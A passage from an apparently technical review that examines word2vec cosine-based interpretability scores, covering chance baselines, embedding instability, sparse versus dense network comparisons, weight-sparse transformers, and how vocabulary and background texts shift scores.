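Mimno and Thompson attribute the cone to the random words used in training. A real neighbour pulls a word's vector toward its own second vector, while the random words push it away from theirs. At the start, all the dot products are near zero, so the logistic function gives about 0.5 for every pair, and each push is as strong as the pull. With five random words, the pushes outweigh the pull five to one. All words move away from the same pool of second vectors, so the word vectors drift together in one direction and the second vectors in the opposite direction. Mimno and Thompson varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, with ten training runs per setting, and the word vectors lined up more strongly with their average as the number rose.

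The size of the drift depends on the version of word2vec. Elekes, Schäler and Böhm (2017), in *On the Various Semantics of Similarity in Word Embedding Models*, trained both versions, skip-gram and CBOW (which Google apparently used), on the same billion words. Skip-gram generally gave higher cosines, and few of its word pairs were below zero.

Figures from Mu and Viswanath allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The average dot product of two randomly chosen vectors equals the squared length of the mean vector. Dividing that by the square of the average length gives an approximate cosine for a random pair:

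| Vectors | Average length | Length of the mean vector | Approximate random cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

By these estimates, ten random words would score about 0.29 with the skip-gram vectors, as much as the earlier invented list with two clear groups of five. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which vectors were used.

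In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, a paper on measuring social bias in word vectors, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) directly computed the cosines among 2,000 randomly sampled Google News vectors. The average was 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.074. This average is lower than the estimate in the table partly because the estimate gives long vectors more influence, and perhaps also because the samples differ. Ono and colleagues apparently drew words from Wikipedia articles, while Mu and Viswanath averaged over all 3 million entries, most of them rare.

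The baseline for a unit's score is therefore about 0.06 rather than zero. Averaging over pairs doesn't change the expected value, so ten random words should also score 0.059, but with less variation than a single pair. The standard deviation of the score would be 0.011 if the 45 pairs were independent. They aren't, because each word appears in nine pairs, but the standard deviation is at most 0.033 if the words are drawn independently. A score of 0.15 is clearly above the baseline, but random words could easily score 0.08.

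The baseline also changes how large a difference looks. If one network averages 0.12 and another 0.09, the first average is a third higher, but it's twice as far above the chance baseline of 0.06.

Ono and colleagues brought the average cosine between random words close to zero by whitening the vectors, which means subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The Google News average fell to 0.013. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on SimLex-999 and fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on WordSim-353. Whitening would therefore make unit scores easier to read, but probably not much more accurate. It matters far more for vectors from some language models. For the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, the average cosine between random words is 0.997, so nearly any list of words would get an almost perfect score.

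### Common words and rare words

No single baseline is right for every list, because cosines also depend on how common the words are. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias* (2022) trained word2vec on English Wikipedia, sorted the vocabulary into bands by frequency, and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of bands. The average was highest when both words were very common. That could be a side effect of the training method, or common words could really be closer in meaning. Either way, a list of very common words will tend to score higher than a list of rarer words, even if both lists are random.

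The relationship with word frequency may not run in one direction. When Mimno and Thompson scaled their vectors to length 1, the most common and the rarest words were closest to the average vector, and words of medium frequency were furthest from it. Mu and Viswanath found that the directions in which word vectors vary most correlate with word frequency, which suggests that two words can have similar vectors partly because they are equally common.

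The rule for choosing top words therefore affects the score expected by chance as well as the list. Ranking by raw difference in frequency tends to pick more common words than ranking by correlation does, so two rules applied to the same unit can give lists with different chance scores. A fairer test would compare each list with random words of similar frequency.

### How stable the cosines are

Word2vec starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same text gives two different sets of vectors. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured the difference by counting how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours appear in both sets. The average overlap for "international" was four words out of ten in three models trained on arts coverage from the *New York Times*. Across all the models and corpora in the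 study, overlap was 47% for numerals, the most stable kind of word, and about 30% for nouns and verbs. Overlap was higher between models trained on the same kind of text. Word2vec was considerably less stable than GloVe, which builds its vectors from a table of co-occurrence counts.

Similarity also depends on which documents the vectors were trained on. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that small changes to the training text, even the inclusion of specific documents, can substantially alter the distances between a word and its neighbours. In a talk about the work, they showed that the neighbours of "marijuana" in the *New York Times* sports pages include "steroid", "testing" and "suspensions". A unit that had learned about drug policy from court records would score low with vectors like those.

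These results probably overstate the problem for the word2vec score. Antoniak and Mimno found stronger effects in small corpora, and the arts corpus contains about 690,000 words, while Google trained on about 100 billion. Neighbour lists also change more easily than the cosines used to rank them. In Google's example, the cosines of the ninth and tenth neighbours of "Chinese river" differ by less than 0.001, so a tiny change could push one of them off the list while hardly affecting an average over 45 pairs.

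Everyone who uses the Google News file also gets the same cosines, so the scores are repeatable but not necessarily accurate, since any accident of that one training run affects them all. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over models trained on many resampled versions of the corpus. A researcher could do that with a public corpus such as Wikipedia, but not with Google's vectors alone.

### Whether the cosines are arbitrary

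A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosines at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommendation models that give each user and each item a vector and use the dot product of the two as the prediction. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by a constant and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by that constant leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

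The same trick works on word2vec's objective because it contains only dot products between words' vectors and neighbours' second vectors. If "goal" has the vector (1, 1), "bank" has (1, −1), and "referee" has the second vector (1, 2), the dot products with "referee" are 3 and −1, and the cosine between "goal" and "bank" is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of the word vectors and halving that of the second vector gives (2, 1), (2, −1) and (0.5, 2). The dot products are still 3 and −1, but the cosine rises to 0.6.

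Steck and colleagues proved their results only for linear matrix factorisation, in which the model approximates a table of data by multiplying two smaller tables. They compared two common ways of penalising large numbers in those tables. If the penalty applies to the product, the stretching is unrestricted, so the cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permitted stretching gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosines are unique, though they leave open whether these are the best measure of meaning. They expected deep networks to have similar problems but didn't prove it. They mention word2vec only to say that its way of sampling random words gave impressive similarities.

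Other researchers have made the same case for word vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) points out that these models can have equally good solutions with different cosine similarities. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that for skip-gram with negative sampling, equally good solutions can differ by any invertible linear transformation, not just by stretching.

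Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to how the vectors are trained. If training keeps a model's vectors at length 1, arbitrary stretching would break that constraint, so the cosines are no longer free to vary. The published proof omits some special arrangements of vectors that still have length 1 after stretching, though a large vocabulary is unlikely to form one. This defence doesn't apply to the Google News vectors, because word2vec trains on unrestricted dot products and researchers divide by the lengths afterwards. Bouhsine lists this among the cases where the objection stands.

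The better defence of word2vec is that its training procedure determines what its objective leaves open. With very small steps, each update changes the sum of squares of a given coordinate by the same amount in the word vectors as in the second vectors. Both sums start near zero, so they stay roughly equal, and training cannot reach a solution with one set stretched and the other shrunk. The resulting cosines also correlate with human judgments of relatedness at around 0.7, which would not happen if they were arbitrary.

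The objection still holds in part, because a cosine reflects a particular set of vectors and how they were trained, rather than the two words themselves. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that don't change when the coordinates do. In word2vec these include the dot products between words and neighbours, but calculating them requires the second set of vectors, which users normally discard after training.

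## Comparisons of networks using the score

Three papers from Nevin Zhang's group used the score to compare neural networks, and all three concluded that sparse networks are easier to interpret. In a sparse network, each hidden unit connects to only some of the units below it, while in a dense, or fully connected, network it connects to all of them. The sparse networks usually scored higher, but it's less clear why, because the group chose the connections by grouping correlated words, and that alone could raise the score.

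### A sparse network for word counts

In their 2016 paper, Chen and colleagues started from the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of visible units for the data and one layer of hidden units. "Restricted" means that units in the same layer are not connected. Training adjusts the network's weights, without labeled answers, so that it assigns a high probability to documents like those in the collection.

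The version for word counts is known as Replicated Softmax. Given a document of D words, hidden unit j turns on with probability

$$P(h_j = 1) = \sigma\Big(D\,a_j + \sum_k W_{jk}\, n_k\Big)$$

where $n_k$ is the count of word k, $W_{jk}$ is the weight between that word and the unit, and $a_j$ is the unit's constant. This is nearly the calculation for the football unit from earlier, except that the constant counts once per word of the document. The short football report, with "goal" twice and "match" once, has a weighted sum of 2.5. Three words at −0.5 each bring the total down to 1.0, for a probability of 0.73.

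In the standard network, every hidden unit has a weight for every word. To build a sparse one, Chen and colleagues first ran hierarchical latent tree analysis, which sorts the vocabulary into groups of strongly correlated words, gives each group a hidden variable, and then groups those variables in the same way. They then removed the lower layer of variables and connected each upper variable directly to all the words beneath it. At this stage, each word belongs to exactly one unit.

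That is too strict for many words. *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion*, which reuses the method, gives the example of "apple", which goes with both fruit words and technology words. Chen and colleagues therefore added connections. For each unit and each word outside its group, they calculated the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the unit's state helps to predict the word when the state of the word's own unit is already known. It is zero if the tree already accounts for the relationship. They connected each unit to the words with the highest values until it had connections to about 20% of the vocabulary.

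The comparisons used 1,740 papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, 16,980 CiteULike articles and 300,000 *New York Times* stories. The vocabularies had 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 words, so a sparse unit was connected to roughly 200, 400 or 2,000 of them. The baselines were a fully connected network with the same number of hidden units as the sparse one, and a pruned version of that network. Pruning removes each unit's weakest connections, retrains the network for one pass through the data, and repeats until the network has as few connections as the sparse one.

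| Collection | Hidden units | Fully connected | Pruned | Sparse | Sparse against fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 112 | 0.1102 | 0.1006 | 0.1235 | +12% |
| CiteULike | 194 | 0.1499 | 0.1449 | 0.1725 | +15% |
| *New York Times* | 326 | 0.1407 | 0.1420 | 0.1433 | +2% |

The CiteULike results suggest that overfitting does not explain the fully connected networks' low scores, although these networks were too large for two of the collections. Pruning largely removed the overfitting on CiteULike, cutting the perplexity on unseen articles from 913 to 584, slightly better than the sparse network's 597, but the pruned network still scored 16% below the sparse one. On the *New York Times*, by far the largest collection, the fully connected and sparse networks scored nearly the same.

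### Deeper networks for classifying text

The networks in the two 2018 papers had several hidden layers and sorted documents into categories. Li and colleagues called theirs a Tree Receptive Field network, or TRF-net. They measured the mutual information between words, which is how much one word's presence helps to predict another's, and linked the whole vocabulary into the tree with the highest total mutual information. Then they picked a word as a centre and created a hidden unit connected only to the words within six links of it. The next centre was five links away, so neighbouring groups of words could overlap. They borrowed the idea from image networks, in which a unit receives input from a small patch of pixels.

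Once a layer was in place, they trained it to reconstruct documents from corrupted copies, treated its units as the new "words", and built another tree on top. The networks in their main comparison have three hidden layers. For every ten tree-based units, each layer also has one unit connected to everything below, to catch patterns that the groups miss. They then trained the whole network on the classification task.

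The Tree Skeleton Expansion network (TSE-Net) extends the sparse Boltzmann machine to several layers, and each unit in the sparse part connects to 5% of the units below. Above the sparse part is one more hidden layer, called the feature layer. Most of the network's information reaches it through full connections to the highest sparse layer. A few units in the feature layer connect fully to the lower layers instead, including the words.

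Both papers scored only the top hidden layer, which complicates the claim about sparsity. In a TSE-Net, that is apparently the feature layer, whose units are densely connected. A high score there would mean that dense units stacked on a sparse network have coherent word lists, not that sparsely connected units do.

Both papers used Yelp reviews, DBPedia encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo! Answers and stories from AG's News, with between 110,000 and 1.39 million training documents each. (They left a Chinese dataset out of the scoring because most of its words have no Google News vector.) Their scores fit in one table:

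| Dataset | Dense | Pruned | TRF-net | TSE-Net | TRF-net against dense | TSE-Net against dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.1117 | 0.1002 / 0.1000 | 0.1176 | 0.1632 | +5% | +46% |
| DBPedia | 0.0497 | 0.0553 | 0.0577 | 0.0609 | +16% | +23% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.1632 | 0.1553 | 0.1754 | 0.1729 | +7% | +6% |
| AG's News | 0.0595 | 0.0561 | 0.0527 | 0.0531 | −11% | −11% |

The dense column has one number per dataset because the two papers report the same dense scores to four decimal places. Their accuracies for the dense networks are also identical, so they almost certainly used the same dense networks. On AG's News, both sparse networks therefore scored lower than the same dense network, which is weaker evidence against sparsity than if each had scored lower than a different one. Likewise, the six results that favour sparsity on the other three datasets aren't independent.

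The TSE-Net's 46% gain over the dense network on Yelp is by far the largest in any of the papers. Sparsity alone can't explain it, because the TRF-net is also sparse and has the same accuracy, 59.14%, but scored only 5% above the dense network. Something about how the TSE-Net arranges its connections, or about its top layer, must matter more, though neither paper discusses this.

Classification accuracy doesn't explain the scores either. On AG's News, the TRF-net was the most accurate of the four networks, at 91.80%, but had the lowest interpretability score. On Yahoo! Answers, the dense network was the most accurate, but both sparse designs had higher interpretability scores.

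The size of the top layer is harder to rule out. The published parameter counts and the layer sizes the researchers tried together imply that the dense networks had top layers of 512 units on Yelp and Yahoo! Answers, 2,048 on AG's News and about 120 on DBPedia. Li and colleagues approximately matched the sizes of their top layers, but neither paper gives the size of the layer it scored in its sparse networks.

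### The published word lists

Chen and colleagues printed nine word lists from their sparse Boltzmann machines, and Li and colleagues printed twelve from their TRF-nets. Both groups of authors described the lists as "clearly meaningful". That's true of many of them, but not all:

| Dataset | Clear list | More doubtful list |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS | markov likelihood conditional posterior probabilities | spike neuron pruning weight rules |
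| CiteULike | ancestral species selection duplication evolution | models model modeling causal modelling |
| *New York Times* | gene patient doctor medical physician | george_bush laura_bush bill_clinton tournament jew |
| Yelp | tasteless unseasoned flavorless | vindaloo tortas spicey wink drapes |
| Yahoo! Answers | pagans atheist mormons apostle | xp desktop adobe peut cpu |
| AG's News | mozilla mainframe microprocessors | noted furious harsh concessions |

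The Yelp unit with "tasteless unseasoned flavorless" is plainly about bland food. The one with "vindaloo tortas spicey wink drapes" has an Indian curry, Mexican sandwiches and a misspelling of "spicy", followed by two words unrelated to food. "Spike neuron pruning weight rules" seems to combine neuroscience with the training of artificial networks through the word "neuron". The CiteULike list beginning "models model modeling" is easy to interpret, but four of its five words are forms of one word, which probably inflates its score.

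The list with the Bushes and Bill Clinton may make more sense than it seems. The 2016 ranking ignores the signs of the weights, so "tournament" could be a word that turns the unit off. If so, the unit may separate politics from sport.

These lists can't show that sparse networks are clearer than dense ones, because neither paper printed any lists from a dense network. The authors also chose which units to show, and printed only the first three to five of each unit's ten words, which tend to be the most closely related. Printing the lists for ten randomly chosen units from each network, with their scores, would have been more informative.

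### What pruning does to the score

Pruned networks are the best available test of whether sparsity by itself raises the score, because they have few connections and those connections were not chosen by grouping words. They scored lower than the dense networks they came from on five of the seven datasets, by about 10% on Yelp, 9% on NIPS, 6% on AG's News, 5% on Yahoo! Answers and 3% on CiteULike. They scored 1% higher on the *New York Times* and 11% higher on DBPedia.

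Li and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining after pruning makes hidden units less interpretable. But their experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of pruning. They described each unit by the words that correlate with its activation, and removing connections changes the activation even before retraining.

The 2016 experiment does separate the effects of pruning and retraining, although Chen and colleagues don't point this out. A unit's top words there are those with the largest absolute weights, and pruning removes the smallest weights. Even on NIPS, which has the smallest vocabulary, a fully pruned unit keeps about 200 connections. Pruning therefore can't remove any of a unit's current top ten words, and the list changes only when retraining adjusts the remaining weights. So the falls in score on NIPS and CiteULike must come from retraining, as Li and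 colleagues suspected. The retrained weights may simply be compensating for the removed connections.

Making a trained dense network sparse usually lowered its score, so the claim that sparse connections make units more interpretable is too broad. At most, the evidence supports a claim about particular ways of choosing the connections.

### Sparsity or the grouping of words

The group's sparse designs all start by finding words that tend to occur in the same documents, and such words often have similar word2vec vectors. If a unit's inputs come mostly from one set of these words, its top-word list is likely to be coherent almost regardless of what the unit learns.

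The advantage is most direct in the sparse Boltzmann machine. A word without a connection has a weight of zero, so it can't enter a list ranked by weight. On NIPS, a dense unit's ten words can come from the whole vocabulary of 1,000, while a sparse unit's come from about 200 that the algorithm has already selected for being related. The 2018 networks rank words by correlation, so any word can enter the list, but a unit built on a group of football words will still tend to correlate with football words.

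The same trees score well without a neural network on top. In a 2016 paper, Chen and colleagues used latent tree analysis as a topic model and scored four words per topic. On the *New York Times* the tree topics averaged 0.337, against 0.250 for the best rival that finished running. On NIPS papers with a 1,000-word vocabulary they averaged 0.253, and the rivals ranged from 0.119 to 0.243. Chen and colleagues found in 2017 that topics from a later version of the tree model again had the highest compactness in every case. These scores can't be compared with the ten-word scores for hidden units, but they suggest that the trees supply coherent groups of words before any network is trained.

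Some of that coherence comes from different forms of the same word. In the topic paper, the researchers ignored the lowest layer of tree variables because its topics were too narrow and often consisted of forms of one word, such as "image" and "images". The sparse Boltzmann machine also drops that layer, but words that the tree joined there stay together in higher layers. One of the machine's NIPS units has the list "pixel pca image pixels images", which includes both the singular and plural of "pixel" and "image".

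If the aim is to build networks that people can understand, grouping related words in advance seems a good way to do it, and the score should not penalise a method for succeeding. But the design and the score both reward words that go together, so the score will tend to miss units that are understandable in some other way. Suppose a unit in a Yelp network responds to angry customers and has the top words "refund rude cockroach overcharged". A reader can easily see what these words have in common, but their vectors may not be close.

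A few more measurements would have made these comparisons much more informative. The most useful would be the score of a network with the same number of units and connections, but with the connections chosen at random. The score of the word groups before any training would also help, by showing how much the network adds. Li and colleagues trained TRF-nets without the fully connected units, and the TSE-Net researchers trained networks without the direct paths from lower layers. Both groups published the accuracies of these sparser versions but not their interpretability scores. Li and colleagues also trained dense networks with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, but left them out of the interpretability comparison.

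### How much the differences mean

None of the three papers gives a margin of error for its scores. The omission is odd in the 2018 papers, which ran each experiment three times and report the variation in accuracy. The topic paper does give margins for compactness, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 over three runs. If the scores of hidden units varied by a similar amount, the CiteULike gap of 0.0226 and the TSE-Net's gap of 0.0515 on Yelp would exceed the margin of error, but the *New York Times* gap of 0.0026 and the smaller 2018 gaps might not.

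The comparison also depends on how much scores vary among units. If unit scores within a network have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the units are independent, the standard error of the difference between two networks' mean scores is 0.08 × √(2/F), where F is the number of units in each. For the *New York Times*, with 326 units, the standard error is 0.006, more than twice the observed gap. For NIPS it is 0.011, and the gap is 0.013. Only the CiteULike gap is clearly larger than its standard error of 0.008. The 0.08 is a guess, but Chen and colleagues had the unit scores and could easily have reported the actual standard deviation.

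If we ignore the sizes of the differences and count only their directions, the sparse designs scored higher on six of the seven datasets, each of which has one dense network. If sparse and dense networks were equally likely to score higher, the sparse designs would do so on at least six datasets one time in 16. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, and all seven results come from one research group testing its own methods.

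The DBPedia and AG's News comparisons may be uninformative. Random words in the Google News vectors have an average cosine of about 0.059, and every network's score on these two datasets lies between 0.049 and 0.061. By this measure, the typical unit's top words are no more related than random words. The chance level for these vocabularies could differ somewhat, since cosines depend on how common the words are. Until someone measures it, the TSE-Net's 23% gain on DBPedia and its 11% loss on AG's News both look like differences between scores near chance. On Yelp, subtracting 0.059 from the scores increases the TSE-Net's relative advantage, and its average is about twice as far above chance as the dense network's.

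The papers also lack human judges, although a suitable test already existed when the first of them appeared. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), three people looked at sets of five words and tried to pick out the one that didn't belong. Four were the top words of one dimension of a set of word vectors, and the fifth came from elsewhere. The researchers wanted to know whether word vectors are easier to interpret when most of their entries are zero, which is a different kind of sparsity from having few connections. The same test would have worked on the lists from dense, pruned and sparse networks, and about a hundred lists from each would have been enough to learn something.

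### Sparse language models

Other researchers, who don't use the word2vec score, now have better evidence that sparse connections help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For a given task, the researchers looked for the circuit, the set of units and connections that the model needs to perform it. At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones.

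Training determined which of these connections survived, and nobody sorted words into groups beforehand, so the built-in advantage of the tree-based networks doesn't apply. The earlier papers pruned connections only after a dense network had finished learning, whereas the newer method, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), progressively tightens the limit on weights during training. That difference in timing might be why sparsity helps here when it mostly didn't in the pruned networks, although the measures are so different that it's hard to be sure.

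Many neurons in these circuits match simple concepts, such as "tokens following a single quote" and "depth of list nesting" in models that process computer code. Both neurons would probably get low word2vec scores despite having short, exact descriptions, because almost any word can follow a quotation mark and the depth of a nested list doesn't depend on the words in it.

The researchers tested the circuits using what the review calls mean ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its average value so that it no longer carries information about the input. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is averaged out, and necessary if averaging out the circuit ruins performance. The sparse models' circuits passed both tests, and there is no comparable check for a list of top words.

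*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights. For each weight, the researchers tried to explain on which inputs it measurably affects the model's output. They automated the testing of these explanations because even a small sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. A substantial fraction of the weights had an explanation that passed the test, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

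*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that making these models sparser generally makes them easier to interpret but less capable, and that larger sparse models reduce this trade-off. The 2018 classifiers hardly showed this loss of capability. Sparse models also take substantially more computation to train than ordinary ones, and researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

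## How scores shift with the dataset and the vocabulary

The TSE-Net scored 0.17 on Yahoo! Answers and 0.05 on AG's News, and the dense networks had nearly the same gap, with 0.16 and 0.06. On each of these datasets, the highest and lowest scores differ by less than 0.02, so the choice of dataset affects the score much more than the choice of network. Each dataset has its own vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the Google News vectors suit some vocabularies better than others. A higher score on a different dataset therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network is easier to interpret. *Learning Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks via Tree Skeleton Expansion* avoids this problem by comparing networks only within a dataset.

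### Words with no vector

Google's word2vec program builds its vocabulary from the training text, so a word that never occurs there has no vector and must be skipped. The paper that introduced the score reports that skipped words were infrequent but gives no count, and its datasets contained only academic papers and newspaper stories. Later datasets include restaurant reviews and questions typed by the public, where misspellings and slang are more common.

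Skipping a few words does little harm, and doesn't bias the average if words go missing at random. But the number of pairs falls quickly, from 45 for ten words to 21 for seven and 10 for five. A unit with nine missing words has no pairs and so no score, and the researchers don't explain how they would handle it. The model score gives every unit equal weight, so a unit scored on a single pair counts as much as one scored on 45.

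The researchers left Sogou News, a set of Chinese news articles in five categories, out of the interpretability comparison. Its text is in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, and most of its vocabulary has no Google News vector, so skipping the words without one was not an option. The dense network and the TSE-Net both classified the articles with 96% accuracy, so their units had clearly learned something useful about the words. Someone who reads Chinese might have found those units easy to understand.

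The researchers were right to leave out Sogou, because even the words that do have vectors could have misled them. Without tone marks, the Chinese word for "dragon" is written "long", which would get the vector of the English adjective. But the researchers don't say how many missing words would rule a dataset out, so one missing a fifth of its vocabulary might have stayed in the comparison without readers knowing.

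### Words with the wrong vector

A word can also have a vector that doesn't fit the way the documents use it. This is harder to notice, because the lookup succeeds.

Capitalization is one cause of these shifts. The group's printed word lists are in lower case, even for names such as "beijing" and "hinton", and the researchers don't say whether they restored the capitals before looking the words up. If they didn't, "turkey" in the list for a unit about the eastern Mediterranean might have a vector learned mostly from recipes and Thanksgiving stories. The words "jordan" and "amazon" would have similar problems.

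Joining phrases into single tokens can also affect the scores. In their 2017 topic paper, Chen and colleagues joined frequent phrases in papers on artificial intelligence with hyphens, as in "neural-network" and "deep-learning". Google's word2vec file uses underscores instead, so these tokens match nothing unless someone converts them, and the paper doesn't mention doing so. Chen and colleagues scored four words per topic. For the topic that begins "neural-network layer deep architecture", a failed lookup would leave "layer", "deep" and "architecture". Anyone in the field would recognise the subject from those three words, but in news text "layer" is more likely to describe cakes, "deep" water and "architecture" buildings.

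Such tokens can make up a large part of a vocabulary. Poon, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Collocations in Hierarchical Latent Tree Analysis for Topic Modeling*, create them by joining two neighbouring words if both are already in the vocabulary. They then keep the 5,000 tokens, single or joined, that score highest on a measure of how informative they are. Joined phrases made up 19% of the vocabulary for papers on language processing, 24% for NIPS papers, 28% for Reuters news stories and 34% for European Union legal documents. Joining phrases raised the topics' co-occurrence coherence on three of the four collections, but it can also make topics harder to score by other measures.

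The lists that Poon and colleagues printed from NIPS papers show how badly news vectors can fit a technical field. One list contains "convolutional", the researchers' surnames "sutskever" and "krizhevsky", and "cnn", which means a convolutional neural network here but a television channel in the news. Another begins "pearl reasoning", where "pearl" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A third includes "gan", short for generative adversarial network. Researchers invented these networks in 2014, a year after Google released its vectors, so any vector for "gan" must represent something else.

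Misspellings may affect the scores less than one would expect. According to O'Reilly's *Word2Vec from Google News*, the file includes some misspelled words, such as "mispelled", and leaves out some very common ones, such as "a", "and" and "of". The omissions do no harm because the researchers remove such words from the documents. A common misspelling may well have a vector close to that of the correct spelling, but a rare one probably has no vector.

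### Larger vocabularies

The closest thing to a controlled test of vocabulary size comes from a study of latent tree topic models. Chen and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 1,955 NIPS papers, with vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 words, and kept the documents and word vectors the same. They chose the words by average TF-IDF, which favours words that occur often in a limited number of documents.

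They compared their own method, hierarchical latent tree analysis (HLTA), with several others. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) and hierarchical Pachinko allocation (hPAM) extend LDA to produce a hierarchy of topics, while CorEx builds a hierarchy of hidden variables without a full probability model of the documents. The table also includes HLTA-c, a version of HLTA for word counts from Chen et al. (2017). The hPAM figures come from the same paper.

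| Method | 1,000 words | 5,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLTA | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.265 |
| HLTA-c | 0.228 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| CorEx | 0.243 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| hPAM | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| nHDP, word counts | 0.164 | 0.147 | 0.138 |

All these scores use four-word lists, so their levels can't be set beside the ten-word scores of hidden units.

The effect of vocabulary size depends on the method, so no simple correction for it would work. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 5,000 words raised HLTA's score by a tenth and cut CorEx's by a third. Both changes are well outside the margins of error over three runs, which were at most 0.018 for these two methods.

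The vocabulary also affects whether HLTA looks clearly better than CorEx or about equal to it. With 1,000 words, HLTA scores only 0.010 higher, which is less than CorEx's margin of error. With 5,000 words, it scores 72% higher.

However, the number of topics probably changed along with the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary size. HLTA builds its topics from groups of words, so a larger vocabulary generally gives it more topics. Chen and colleagues set the other methods to produce roughly as many topics as HLTA, so with the larger vocabularies, nHDP and CorEx had to find more topics in the same 1,955 papers. That could explain their falling scores, since Mimno and colleagues found that the smallest topics in a large model were usually poor. HLTA may have gained because the extra words gave it more closely related words to choose from. Holding the number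 of topics fixed while changing the vocabulary would separate these effects.

The older coherence score, based on co-occurrence in the collection itself, fell for every method as the vocabulary grew. HLTA's went from −5.95 to −7.74 and then −8.15, where higher is better. Between 1,000 and 5,000 words, HLTA's word2vec score rose while its coherence fell. Coherence probably fell partly because rarer words tend to appear together in fewer documents. On posts from online newsgroups, the same increase in vocabulary left HLTA's word2vec score at 0.239 and lowered CorEx's from 0.185 to 0.156, so the size of the effect also depends on the documents.

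### Different documents

The score also shifts with the documents, even when the vocabulary stays at 10,000 words. HLTA scored 0.265 on NIPS papers and 0.337 on *New York Times* stories, while nHDP went from 0.138 to 0.250. Vectors trained on news may suit news stories better than machine-learning papers. The newspaper collection also has about 150 times as many documents, which should help any method find better topics.

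Comparing scores across datasets can lead readers to pick the wrong method. HLTA outscored nHDP on every collection, but nHDP's 0.250 on the *New York Times* is higher than HLTA's 0.239 on the newsgroup posts.

The ranking of methods can be more stable than their scores. O'Callaghan and colleagues compared topic models on six collections: articles from the BBC and *Guardian* websites, two samples of the *New York Times*, and two sets of Wikipedia pages. They trained skip-gram vectors on a January 2014 copy of Wikipedia. They first cleaned the Wikipedia text much as they had cleaned the collections, removing the same 671 common words and reducing the rest to their dictionary forms. This should have prevented most mismatches of spelling and word form.

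O'Callaghan and colleagues compared LDA with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of words and documents as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. In all six collections, the version of NMF that gives less weight to words found in many documents regularly had the highest word2vec score, and standard LDA always scored lower. Four of the collections were news and two came from Wikipedia, so the result didn't depend on the documents resembling the text behind the vectors. They cared more about the differences between methods than about the scale of the scores.

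Their word2vec scores agreed with normalised PMI, a version of PMI with a fixed range, but not with log conditional probability, which ranked standard LDA first. They traced the disagreement to general words, using "school" as an example. In their Wikipedia text, "year" appears in 8% of 20-word windows and "education" in 1%. "School" appears with "year" in 0.5% of windows and with "education" in 0.4%. Log conditional probability scores "year" higher because it doesn't account for how common the second word is. PMI corrects for this, and word2vec apparently does too.

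General words affect comparisons across datasets. A dataset whose lists contain many of them will tend to get a low word2vec score and a high score by conditional probability. With 100 topics on the BBC articles, for example, "year" appeared in 30% of standard LDA's lists and "people" in 18%. The agreement between word2vec and PMI is weaker support for either measure than it seems, because O'Callaghan and colleagues calculated both from the same Wikipedia text.

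### Different background texts

Tweets are hard to score with any general set of vectors. Fang (2019), in *Analysing political events on Twitter*, gives an example topic with the words "#theresamaypm #iamteamgb #rio #brexit minister people speech @harryslaststand michelle britain". The four hashtags don't appear in Wikipedia, so a score that uses vectors trained on Wikipedia leaves out "#brexit", the word that best identifies the subject. If the user name is missing too, only five words and ten pairs remain.

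Fang therefore trained vectors on about 30 million random tweets from the first half of 2015. The experiments compared them with ready-made GloVe vectors, some trained on Wikipedia and some on other tweets. The table shows how the average score of the same LDA topics, found in tweets by New York journalists, changes across six of these sets of vectors. Each topic has a list of ten words, which is scored with the same formula as for hidden units.

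| Source of the vectors | Numbers per word | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, tweets | 100 | 0.266 |
| GloVe, tweets | 200 | 0.240 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 200 | 0.168 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 300 | 0.129 |
| Trained for the study, tweets | 200 | 0.085 |
| Trained for the study, tweets | 500 | 0.065 |

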